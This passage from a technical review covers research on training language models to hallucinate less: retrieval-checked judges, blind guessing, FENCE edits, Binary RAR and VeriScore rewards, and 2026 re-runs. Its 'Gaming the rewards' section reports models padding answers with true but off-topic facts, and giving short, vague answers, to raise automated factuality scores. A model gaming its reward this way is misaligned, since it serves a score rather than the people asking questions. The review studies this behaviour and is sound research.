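In training, a retrieved document can supply the content of an answer the model learns to imitate, or serve as a reference for grading answers the model wrote without it. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried both in *FLAME*, using the same pretrained model, Llama-2-7B. In a pilot study, the model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory and ten more with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. Lin and colleagues trained closed-book models on these texts and tested them on 183 other people, some famous and some obscure.

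| Training | Score of the text's source | Score of the resulting model | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Imitate the model's own biographies | 39.1% | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Imitate biographies written with retrieval | 55.4% | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| Prefer whichever of its own biographies scores higher | 39.1% before selection | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
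| Prefer biographies written with retrieval to its own | 55.4% against 39.1% | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Each score is the average share of claims that FactScore found supported, and both score columns are for people in the test set. The models in the last two rows were trained with DPO, starting from the model that had learned to imitate the source of the preferred answers.

Retrieval made the biographies 16 points more accurate, but a model trained to imitate them was two points less accurate than one trained to imitate text written without retrieval. That difference is small for a test of 183 people with no margin of error. The DPO results are stronger evidence because training the model to prefer text written with retrieval lowered its accuracy by 12 points and added 11 false claims to the average biography. When FactScore used Wikipedia only to choose between the model's own biographies,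 accuracy rose by almost four points.

The two DPO runs also differ in how their preference pairs are built. In the harmful run, each pair compares a biography written with retrieval to one written without it, so the model can satisfy the training objective by learning any habit that distinguishes retrieval-written text, such as giving exact dates. In the helpful run, both biographies come from the same source and differ mainly in how many claims are true.

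The gain from checking is also much smaller than the 19 points that Tian and colleagues measured on the same base model, but their test covered only well-known people. The model's weights may contain too little information about obscure people for training on a judge's scores to improve accuracy much.

### How true text can teach guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism. Call a training example unfamiliar if the pretrained model mostly gets its question wrong. Nothing in the weights links such a question to its answer, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn what sort of answer unfamiliar questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". In symbols, it is

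$$G = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(Q, t_i) ,$$

where $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $t_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. The guess is blind because a single distribution of answers, $Q$, has to serve for every question. For biographies of obscure people, it would be something like a plausible birthplace, a plausible university and a prize or two.

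To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions and arranged the data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, but on familiar ones it still favoured the right letter.

They also replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know" in training, and the model then abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they trained another model with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned to questions at random, its abstentions were unrelated to its knowledge.

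Rewards have the same effect. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when a right answer scored +2 and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3. It abstained when abstaining scored 0. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The judge graded every answer correctly in both cases, so the result supports Kalai and colleagues' point about scoring rules.

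On this account, training on FLAME's biographies written with retrieved text taught the model to supply details whether or not it had learned them. The model's own biographies also contain many guesses, which may be why imitating them brought no improvement over the pretrained model.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, varied the amount of unfamiliar material directly. They started from human-written answers in Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and tested which claims a small base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall. They then built three training sets, each with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to edit and 302 refusals. The model knew all of the factual claims that the answers drew from memory in one set, half in another and none in the third.

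| Known claims in the training text | Supported claims in biographies | Number supported | Refusals (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

If unfamiliar claims did harm in proportion to their number, the 0% model should be well below the 50% model, but they are level. Nearly all the benefit appears when the unfamiliar claims are gone completely, and it comes with a jump in refusals. Kang and colleagues' mechanism offers a reason. Once the answers contain only known claims, the only response the model sees to unfamiliar material is a refusal, so refusing becomes its blind guess. Even a moderate number of unfamiliar claims spoils that pattern. (This reading goes beyond what Becker and colleagues tested.)

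*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a competing explanation, forgetting, in which learning new facts disturbs old ones and lowers accuracy on facts that the model knew well and that the training never mentioned. *PRISM* (2026) cites related work by Ghosal and others, in which models trained on poorly stored facts gave generic answers even when they had encoded the right one. Forgetting should reduce the number of true claims, whereas blind guessing should mostly add false ones. In FLAME's pilot, when the model imitated retrieval-written biographies instead of its own, the number of true claims did not change. Under DPO, the model trained to prefer retrieval-written text made 0.8 fewer true claims and 11.2 more false ones. This pattern looks more like guessing, although longer outputs can hide some forgetting.

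### FLAME's remedy

Lin and colleagues then moved from biographies to general instructions and from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one. In their standard training, the model first learns to imitate 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant. It then writes four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions and grades them itself for helpfulness, without any documents. Finally, DPO trains it to prefer the best answer to the worst.

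FLAME changes both stages, but only for prompts that the model itself classifies as needing facts (1,013 of the 3,200). In the imitation stage, it replaces the human answers to these prompts with answers from the pretrained model, prompted with five human-written examples that show the format. In the preference stage, it adds answer pairs chosen by a factuality judge that consults Wikipedia, and discards any pair whose answers differ much in helpfulness.

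The changes can be made separately, which gives four models. FAVA is a set of 141 knowledge-intensive prompts, and the win rate is the share of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the standard model's.

| Fact-based answers to imitate | Preference pairs | Biographies: score | Correct / wrong | FAVA: score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
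| Human | Helpfulness and factuality | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 56.4% | 51.7% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness and factuality | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 58.9% | 51.2% |

On biographies, dropping the human-written answers gained 4.0 points and adding the checked pairs gained 2.6. On FAVA, adding the pairs gained more, 3.5 points compared with 2.1 for dropping the answers. Neither change made the model less helpful. With factuality pairs alone, however, the win rate dropped to 40.8%, so the helpfulness pairs were necessary.

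The top two rows are close to "neither" and "judge only" in the grid, since the models start from the same point and answer closed-book. Training with the helpfulness judge raised the imitation-trained model's false claims from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography and added only 3.5 true claims. The rater-limited hypothesis predicts this kind of damage, but the extra 8.2 make up less than a quarter of the final false claims. The checked pairs removed 4.7 of the 8.2.

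Even this comparison changes what the judge was asked to grade as well as the evidence it had, because the helpfulness judge graded relevance, coverage and clarity rather than accuracy. A judge told to look for false claims, but given no documents, might have produced some of the same improvement.

Training on human-written answers can cause hallucination before any judge is involved. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% when given a few example biographies. It scored 44.7% after imitating the human answers and 49.5% after imitating its own answers to fact-based prompts. Much of the drop comes from longer answers, since the model that imitated people made more true claims (21.1 against 15.3) and twice as many false ones.

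Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 33.2%, with 43.6 false claims per biography. This is worse than the Chat results in Tian and colleagues' study, presumably because the people here are more obscure. Meta trained the model on both human demonstrations and human preferences, so raters alone cannot explain the score.

Sorting the prompts mattered mostly for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs from every instruction, the biography score rose from about 45% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Making more pairs from the same answers brought no clear benefit. Restricting the check to sentences that the model classified as factual raised false claims from 30.3 to 36.8, probably because the classification was unreliable.

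FLAME's imitation step may not work as well on other models. When Becker and colleagues repeated it on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% of claims in biographies were supported after training on human answers, compared with 34.0% after training on the model's own answers. A small model's own answers contain many false claims, and the imitation step does not remove them.

### How accurate the automatic judges are

FLAME's factuality judge agreed only partly with human annotators. It splits an answer into individual claims, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model checks each one against ten retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors the judge found and again by the number people found. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the judge put about two thirds of answer pairs in the same order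 as people did.

Using five passages instead of ten lowered $\tau$ from 0.34 to 0.32, while checking whole sentences instead of single claims lowered it to 0.25. Splitting sentences into claims therefore mattered more than the extra passages. All the judges in that comparison were given some documents.

*FActScore* (2023), which introduced the FactScore program, also tested a judge without retrieved text. That judge either badly misestimated the share of correct claims or ranked three models in the wrong order. Judges with retrieval were consistently better. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting false claims.

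A judge with the right documents can still misread them. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a checker got 62 claims wrong in a setting where the evidence was easy to find. It had the complete reference evidence for 56 of them, so more retrieval would not have helped with those.

Training a judge to use evidence helps more. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built the judge FENCE by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-chat on human verdicts about whether a document supports a claim. They added written explanations of the verdicts and new documents from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. They kept a new document only if a larger Llama model, given that document, reached the same verdict as the human label.

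On a benchmark of ten datasets, the untrained Llama model had a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. Training on the human verdicts raised it to 71.8%, adding the explanations raised it to 73.7%, and adding the extra documents raised it to 74.7%, just below GPT-4's 75.3%. Each judge received a document with every claim, so the final one-point gain comes from training on more varied documents, not from access to documents.

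The kinds of mistakes a reward model makes can matter as much as the number. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models on 10,000 answers each, labelled by FactScore with +2 for every true claim and −3 for every false one. Neither had access to documents when grading. One was trained on answers by GPT-3.5 and the other on answers by Llama-2-7B, the model that both reward models were built on. GPT-3.5 has knowledge that Llama lacks, so its answers contain true claims that a reward model built on Llama cannot recognise, and training on them teaches the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly. Llama's own answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so a reward model trained on them learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

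For the policy trained with the approving judge, 53% of claims in biographies and 54% in plot summaries were true. The policy trained with the suspicious judge reached 64% and 80%, making about as many true claims but far fewer false ones. Both policies started from a model trained to imitate the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, with more than 100,000 examples for biographies. On unseen people and plots, 47% and 45% of that model's claims were true.

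This is good evidence that a judge's mistakes can leave a model producing false statements, as the rater-limited hypothesis holds. It also suggests that a judge without sources can grade well if it treats unfamiliar claims as doubtful. But the judge that did this was also trained on text more like the answers it later graded, which could explain part of its advantage.

### FENCE's corrections and deletions

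Xie and colleagues use their judge, FENCE, to edit training answers as well as to score them. Llama-3-8B-chat writes five biographies of each person, and FENCE checks every claim against documents from the search tools. If a claim fails, they ask Llama whether it is factual, without giving it the documents. If Llama answers "unknown", they have it delete the claim. Otherwise, they have it rewrite the claim using FENCE's explanation. They then train Llama to imitate the best answers and, using DPO, to prefer them to worse ones.

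FENCE deletes false claims that seem unfamiliar to the model, instead of correcting them, because of research on unfamiliar facts. A correction may be true even if the model barely learned it in pretraining. Training the model to state such facts could make it worse at separating what it has learned from what merely sounds right. The test for unfamiliarity is rather indirect, since it checks the false claim and not its replacement. A model may reliably reject the claim that someone was born in Paris without being able to give the correct birthplace.

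The full method raised the share of true claims by 14.45 points for 100 people who did not appear in the training prompts. Xie and colleagues also ran simpler methods, which allow a rough breakdown of the gain.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-chat | True claims | Correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.96% | 17.83 / 17.16 |
| Own answers, scored without documents | 56.80% | 18.69 / 14.22 |
| Own answers, scored by Llama with documents | 58.45% | 18.77 / 13.34 |
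| Own answers, scored by FENCE with documents | 60.89% | 20.07 / 12.89 |
| As above, with all false claims corrected | 64.37% | 20.03 / 11.09 |
| As above, but with unfamiliar false claims deleted | 65.41% | 20.40 / 10.79 |

The row without documents uses the method from *Self-Alignment for Factuality*. It achieved 78% of the gain that Llama achieved as a judge with documents, and 64% when Xie and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-chat. The shares for Tian and colleagues' biographies were similar, from 75% to 88%. In both studies, then, a judge without documents can produce most of the gain from a comparable judge with documents on biographies. The recipes differ, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

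Deleting unfamiliar claims rather than correcting them added 1.04 points, or 0.37 more true claims and 0.30 fewer false ones per biography. The advantage persisted when Xie and colleagues varied how many answers they treated as preferred, so it may well be real, but it is a small part of the 14.45-point gain.

Further rounds of editing kept making the training answers more accurate, but the trained model's score levelled off after the third round. The final model wrote less about obscure people and refused more often to write about them, while it wrote more about popular people.

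### Whether checking transfers facts

The factuality gain from checking against an encyclopedia probably does not come from new knowledge. FLAME's pilot and the FENCE study both tested held-out facts, which alone would rule out the transfer of those facts, even if imitation had helped. FLAME's pilot also suggests another argument, that new knowledge cannot explain the gain if imitating true but unfamiliar text from the same encyclopedia makes a model less factual, but the conclusion does not depend on that result.

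The imitation result shows that accurate training text is not enough to make a model accurate. It leaves open whether the model learned the facts it copied. A closed-book test on the people described in the training text would have shown this, and the model that copied text written with retrieval might have scored higher on it.

FENCE's results also contradict the simple version of the premise. In one comparison, the preferred answers were Llama's biographies with false claims corrected from retrieved documents, and the rejected answers were the uncorrected originals. As in FLAME's harmful run, retrieved facts appeared only in the preferred answers. Yet FENCE's score rose from 50.96% to 58.91%, while FLAME's fell from 35.7% to 23.5%.

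The amount of new material may explain the difference. FENCE changed at most three claims in each of the first three passages of an answer, so the preferred answer was still mostly Llama's own text. FLAME's preferred biographies were written from scratch using ten retrieved passages. The models also differ, as Llama-3-8B-chat is newer and had already been through post-training. Evidently, a few corrections don't have to make a model guess. The full FENCE result therefore combines checking with a small amount of imitation, and scoring alone accounts for 9.93 of its 14.45 points.

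Becker and colleagues provide a cleaner test by using documents only to delete claims. They took Qwen3-4B's own answers, as FLAME does, removed every claim that Wikipedia did not support, and had GPT-4o-mini turn the rest into fluent text for the model to imitate. On WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and other subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 73.0% with unchecked answers to 80.1% with checked ones. The number of true claims hardly changed (7,882 versus 7,842), while false claims fell by about a third, judging by the percentages. This selectivity gain came from ordinary imitation, with no reward and no added retrieved facts. Becker and colleagues also asked the model for longer answers before the check. Without that step, the share was still 79.2%, but there were fewer true claims.

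Their most accurate method used no documents. It trained the model on human-written answers, keeping only the claims the model could already recall, and reached 84.2% accuracy on WildHalu and 56.2% on biographies. But the trained model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and its biographies contained about half as many true claims in total as those from a model trained on the unedited human answers.

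## Binary RAR and VeriScore rewards: the judge reads the web and the model does not

Researchers usually collect preference pairs and edited answers once, before training, so the data don't include the new mistakes the model makes as it trains. Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem by grading new answers at every step, but it needs a judge that can check an answer in seconds. Two teams built such judges in 2025. In both systems, the judge reads web pages, while the model answers from memory during both training and testing.

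### One verdict on the whole answer

The prompts for Binary RAR come from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4.1 selected the ones that call for checkable facts. The researchers ran a Google search for each prompt in advance, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages.

At each training step, the model writes eight answers to each of 16 prompts without seeing the saved web pages. A keyword search picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens each from those pages, and Qwen3-32B compares the answer with them. The models in training, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, are smaller members of the same family. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction, such as a wrong date, and 1 otherwise. A typical run of about 2,000 steps produces about 256,000 verdicts.

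The verifier's instructions are lenient about omissions and about claims the passages don't mention. On short questions, "I don't know" receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer.

Extra claims can therefore only lower an answer's chance of passing, as in the earlier example of short and long biographies. True claims add nothing to the reward, so only the KL penalty keeps the answers from getting shorter.

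### A score for each claim

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a reward function that can reward detail. (Xilun Chen of Meta led this work, and Tong Chen led the work on Binary RAR.) The judge is VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence on them and uses a language model to decide which claims the results support. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, but the Meta team cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel.

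If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and evidence for $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W .$$

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that have support. The second rewards detail. In the third, $W$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. This checks relevance and general quality without using any documents. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

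The first term alone already gives the model a reason to write more. One true claim by itself scores 1/2, while ten true claims score 10/11. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of support changes the expected value from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+p)/(T+2)$, which is an increase whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1} .$$

With the untrained model's average counts, the right-hand side is about 0.50, so at the start of training any claim more likely true than false is worth adding. This threshold rises as the model improves, reaching about 0.71 with the trained model's counts.

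The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 prompts written by Llama 4. The model first learned to reason before answering, by imitating the answer with the highest precision among ten samples. The team then trained it further with either DPO or online GRPO. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

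| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| Online: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Online: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Online: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
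| Online: all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Online: all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. It makes half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model and 23% more supported ones, so the gain appears to go beyond selectivity. The extra supported claims probably came from the weights, because the judge returns only a score and the model never sees the search results.

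Part of the improvement may come from reasoning, though, because the trained model thinks before answering and the untrained one doesn't. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking first more than halved recall failures by itself. The imitation-trained model is a fairer baseline because it reasons too. Online training raised its supported claims from 17.5 to 29.0 and its precision from 55.9% to 68.1%, so the reward evidently did a good deal beyond teaching the model to think first.

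The extra facts may not all have been useful. On Factory-Hard, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, yet GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 47.1% of the time. This set alone accounts for over a third of the average rise in detail. A model can fill its answer to a hard question with easy facts about a related topic, and those facts still raise its count of supported claims.

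The team also did not have people check the answers, which it estimates would cost about $4 per answer. It did use different language models for the VeriScore checks in training and in testing, so the model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one checker.

### Six versions of Qwen3-8B

The Binary RAR study compares more kinds of judge. In the next table, the long-answer columns give the average share of an answer's claims that FactScore did not mark as supported. The short-answer columns give wrong answers as a share of all questions, with "I don't know" allowed. PopQA covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

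| Training of Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallu | Long average | PopQA | GPQA | Short average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| Imitation of high-VeriScore answers | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 60.2 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 57.2 |
| Online: quality judge, no retrieval | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 58.4 |
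| Online: VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Online: Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 27.6 |

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports reductions of 39.3% for long answers and 54.4% for short ones. These figures match the relative drops in the table's two averages.

Three of the arms use VeriScore as the judge. One uses its verdicts to select answers to imitate, one to select preference pairs, and one as the online reward. The long-answer average fell by 1.0, 8.5 and 21.3 points respectively. How training uses the verdicts can matter as much as what information the judge has. So a small gain from an informed judge, as in some of the offline studies, is weak evidence that informed judging doesn't help.

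The Meta results suggest that online training does not explain all of this. DPO reached 67.8% precision and online training 68.1%. DPO's win rate was much lower, but its pairs took no account of relevance. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO, and adding the relevance term raised it by another 11 points. Most of the difference in win rate therefore came from changing what the judge rewarded.

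Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore on long answers comes almost entirely from biographies, since the two are level on WildHallu. The VeriScore run was also shorter, because the researchers stopped it at 1,000 steps when further training made the model worse at other tasks. Binary RAR's lead was wider on Qwen3-4B. Long-answer hallucination fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore. Short-answer hallucination fell from 68.7% to 41.9% with Binary RAR and to 62.2% with VeriScore.

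### Fewer claims and more abstentions

Before Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims per biography, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. False claims fell by about three quarters, from 21.2 to 5.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, which is a clear gain in selectivity.

Dividing false claims by all claims in these counts gives hallucination rates of 70.7% before training and 36.8% after, but the table reports 76.2% and 45.8%. The reported rates are probably averages of the rates for each biography, which give short and long biographies equal weight. Pooling the claims gives long biographies more weight. The Meta model has a similar discrepancy, with average counts that imply 73% precision against a reported 68.1%. Either method is reasonable, but a pooled rate from one study is not directly comparable to an averaged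 rate from another.

The short questions allow a stricter test because the researchers also ran them without letting the model abstain. We can calculate the shares of correct answers and abstentions before training, and the share of correct answers after it, from the error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Attempted answers that were right | Forced-answer accuracy |
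|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 40.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 60.9 | 48.8 |

Forced-answer accuracy changed by 0.4 and 0.6 points. Training taught the model when to abstain, but it added no knowledge of these subjects, or at least none that the model can produce when it has to answer.

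The model chooses fairly well when to abstain. On PopQA, training turned a net 46.8 points of answers into abstentions, and only 2.4 of those points were correct answers. If the model had abstained as often but at random, its correct answers would have fallen to about 10% of questions instead of 18%. On GPQA it lost more correct answers, 4.6 of the 26.3 points it gave up. This may be because GPQA is multiple choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses, which are also lost when the model abstains.

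Even after training, the model is wrong on about 60% of the PopQA questions it attempts. Under a rule that subtracted one point per error, it would still score below zero and would do better to always abstain. The reward also favors abstaining, since "I don't know" always earns 1 and a guess earns 1 only if it is right. A model that followed the reward alone would answer only when certain. This model still guesses because training is finite and the KL penalty keeps it close to its original behavior.

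The VeriScore arm also cut wrong answers on PopQA, from 71.2% to 43.6%, while its forced-answer accuracy slipped from 20.2% to 19.6%. So it too gained by abstaining rather than recalling more. It is harder to tell whether the Meta model's extra true claims reflect better recall, because Chen and colleagues did not test it on short questions with abstention forbidden.

### The quality judge as a control

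Training with the quality judge looks like the comparison that WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow lacked. As with Binary RAR, the same initial model trains online and answers closed-book, but the quality judge has no documents. The trained model's long-answer hallucination rate is 65.4%, compared with 37.5% under Binary RAR. This 28-point gap would measure the effect of the judge's web access if that were the only difference between the judges.

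But the judges also have different instructions. The quality judge grades how good an answer is overall. In one example, the researchers corrected the factual error in an answer, and the judge's score rose by only 0.1. They concluded that it gave more weight to broad coverage than to accuracy. A judge with that rubric could read every relevant page and still reward a long answer with a few mistakes. Binary RAR also gives "I don't know" full marks on short questions, which a judge of general quality has no particular reason to do.

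In the missing arm, Qwen3-32B would get the same instructions to look for contradictions, but no pages to check against. It might still judge quite well, because it has four times as many parameters as the larger model it would grade and presumably knows many facts that model gets wrong. In both the FENCE study and Tian and colleagues' study, judges without documents produced most of the gain on biographies. A fair part of the drop from 61.9% to 37.5% might therefore remain without retrieval, but nobody has measured it.

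The quality judge does provide one useful number. Training with it raised long-answer hallucination by 3.5 points on Qwen3-8B and by 1.9 on Qwen3-4B. The rater-limited hypothesis predicts a rise, and here is one. It is small next to the 61.9% that was there at the start. (Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so earlier judges may have contributed to that 61.9%, and none of these arms can show how much.)

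Results from models trained with accurate judges of other subjects also suggest that what a judge grades matters. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on the same six sets of long-answer questions. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The team suspects that reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and programming lowered the precision. If so, the judges in those runs were seldom mistaken, but none of them graded factual accuracy. The models in each pair differ in other respects, so this remains a hypothesis.

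### Gaming the rewards

Early in the Meta work, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would score that answer highly for both precision and detail.

The ablations show the same behaviour on a larger scale. Adding the detail term to the precision term raised precision from 69.7% to 74.5% and supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3, while unsupported claims barely changed (10.1 to 10.5). Judged by hallucination rate alone, this was the best model, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. The team inspected its output and found that it had been adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

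Chen and colleagues introduce their reward with a different concern, that training for precision makes answers shorter and less detailed. But in their ablation, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. Possible reasons are that the $+1$ in the denominator penalizes very short answers and that the bar for adding claims is low at the start of training.

Training Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward had a similar effect. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compares answers to general instructions, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. The ICML abstract of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes this kind of damage to fewer or more generic claims. With Binary RAR, the win rate was 53.9%, and the average over ten tests of general ability was 62.2, compared with 61.6 before training and 59.6 under VeriScore. But the researchers describe that VeriScore reward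 as the percentage of supported claims. If it had no relevance term, Binary RAR was compared with the version that the Meta team had already found easy to game, and the repaired version might have done better.

The researchers tried to find out which differences between binary RAR and this reward mattered. They turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 0.5, but it was still sensitive to style and made the model less useful. When they rewarded the percentage of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model produced correct but less relevant statements. When they had the verifier rate whole answers from 0 to 10, the model learned which styles the verifier rated higher. A yes-or-no verdict on contradictions in the whole answer worked better than any of these. This may be partly because a style that slightly raises a score on a ten-point scale doesn't change a yes-or-no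 reward if the answer would have passed anyway.

A model can also exploit the yes-or-no reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, which seldom contain an error. This happened in one test with the KL penalty $\beta$ at 0.001, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says in its lay summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", but this is true only with a suitable penalty. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value seems to depend on the run.

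In theory, the change from 0.001 to 0.003 should matter little, because the optimum at both settings is practically the old model with its rejected answers removed. The difference it makes in practice must therefore come from how training gets there. In the earlier worked example, the ideal model's lead over one that always abstains grows from 0.0011 to 0.0033, which is still small but triples the incentive not to abstain on everything.

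### The 2026 re-runs

Both teams evaluated their own rewards. In 2026, Luo and colleagues trained five models with each reward as baselines for their own method and found far smaller effects on the share of true claims. They tested the models closed-book on five sets of long-answer questions that the Meta team had also used, and used GPT-5 for the VeriScore checks. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by the median number for that set of questions, capped at 100%.

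| Starting model | Precision: start | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Recall: start | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

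No entry improves precision by more than 2.5 points. The original Binary RAR run raised the share of supported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in the re-run the share fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

This is hard to see in the main results of Luo and colleagues' paper, which combine precision and recall into one score. The separate figures show that under Binary RAR, Llama-3.1-8B makes more true claims and, since precision did not change, more false ones too. Its combined score still rises from 61.5 to 68.1, which looks like a gain in factuality. The change in its claims is nearly the opposite of what Binary RAR did to Qwen3-8B in the original study.

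The training settings could explain a lot, but Luo and colleagues give only the formulas for both rewards, not the values of $\beta$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ or the number of steps in these runs. A large $\beta$ or a short run would leave a model close to where it started, as the two smaller Qwen models seem to be. It would not explain the Llama models, whose recall rose by 10 to 13 points. Binary RAR doesn't reward extra claims, so a jump in their number is surprising, especially since the jump was almost the same with the VeriScore reward. Something common to both runs, such as the training prompts or an earlier stage of training, is a more likely cause than either reward.

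For Llama-3.1-8B, the two teams' starting scores differ more than their final scores. On the five question sets that both teams used, the Meta team's model went from 42.0% precision to 65.8% with the VeriScore reward, while the model in Luo and colleagues' re-run went from 62.9% to 63.0%. Luo and colleagues first trained the Llama models to reason. If they measured the starting score after that training, it already included some of the improvement, since the Meta team's imitation stage alone added about 10 points on these sets. GPT-5 may also accept claims that the Meta team's smaller checker rejects, although that should raise the trained model's score too.

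Neither explanation covers Qwen3-8B, which reasons without any preliminary training. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, and the original team had shown how much the results depend on $\beta$. The re-runs therefore do not refute the original results. But the evidence for large effects from web-reading judges comes from each team's report of its own system, and another group working from the published formulas did not reproduce those effects.

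Luo and colleagues' own method also used web checks, but only to choose which parts of the model's reasoning GPT-5 should keep when it rewrote the answers for the model to imitate. The method raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%.

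## TruthRL and deployed models: the same comparison with search on and off

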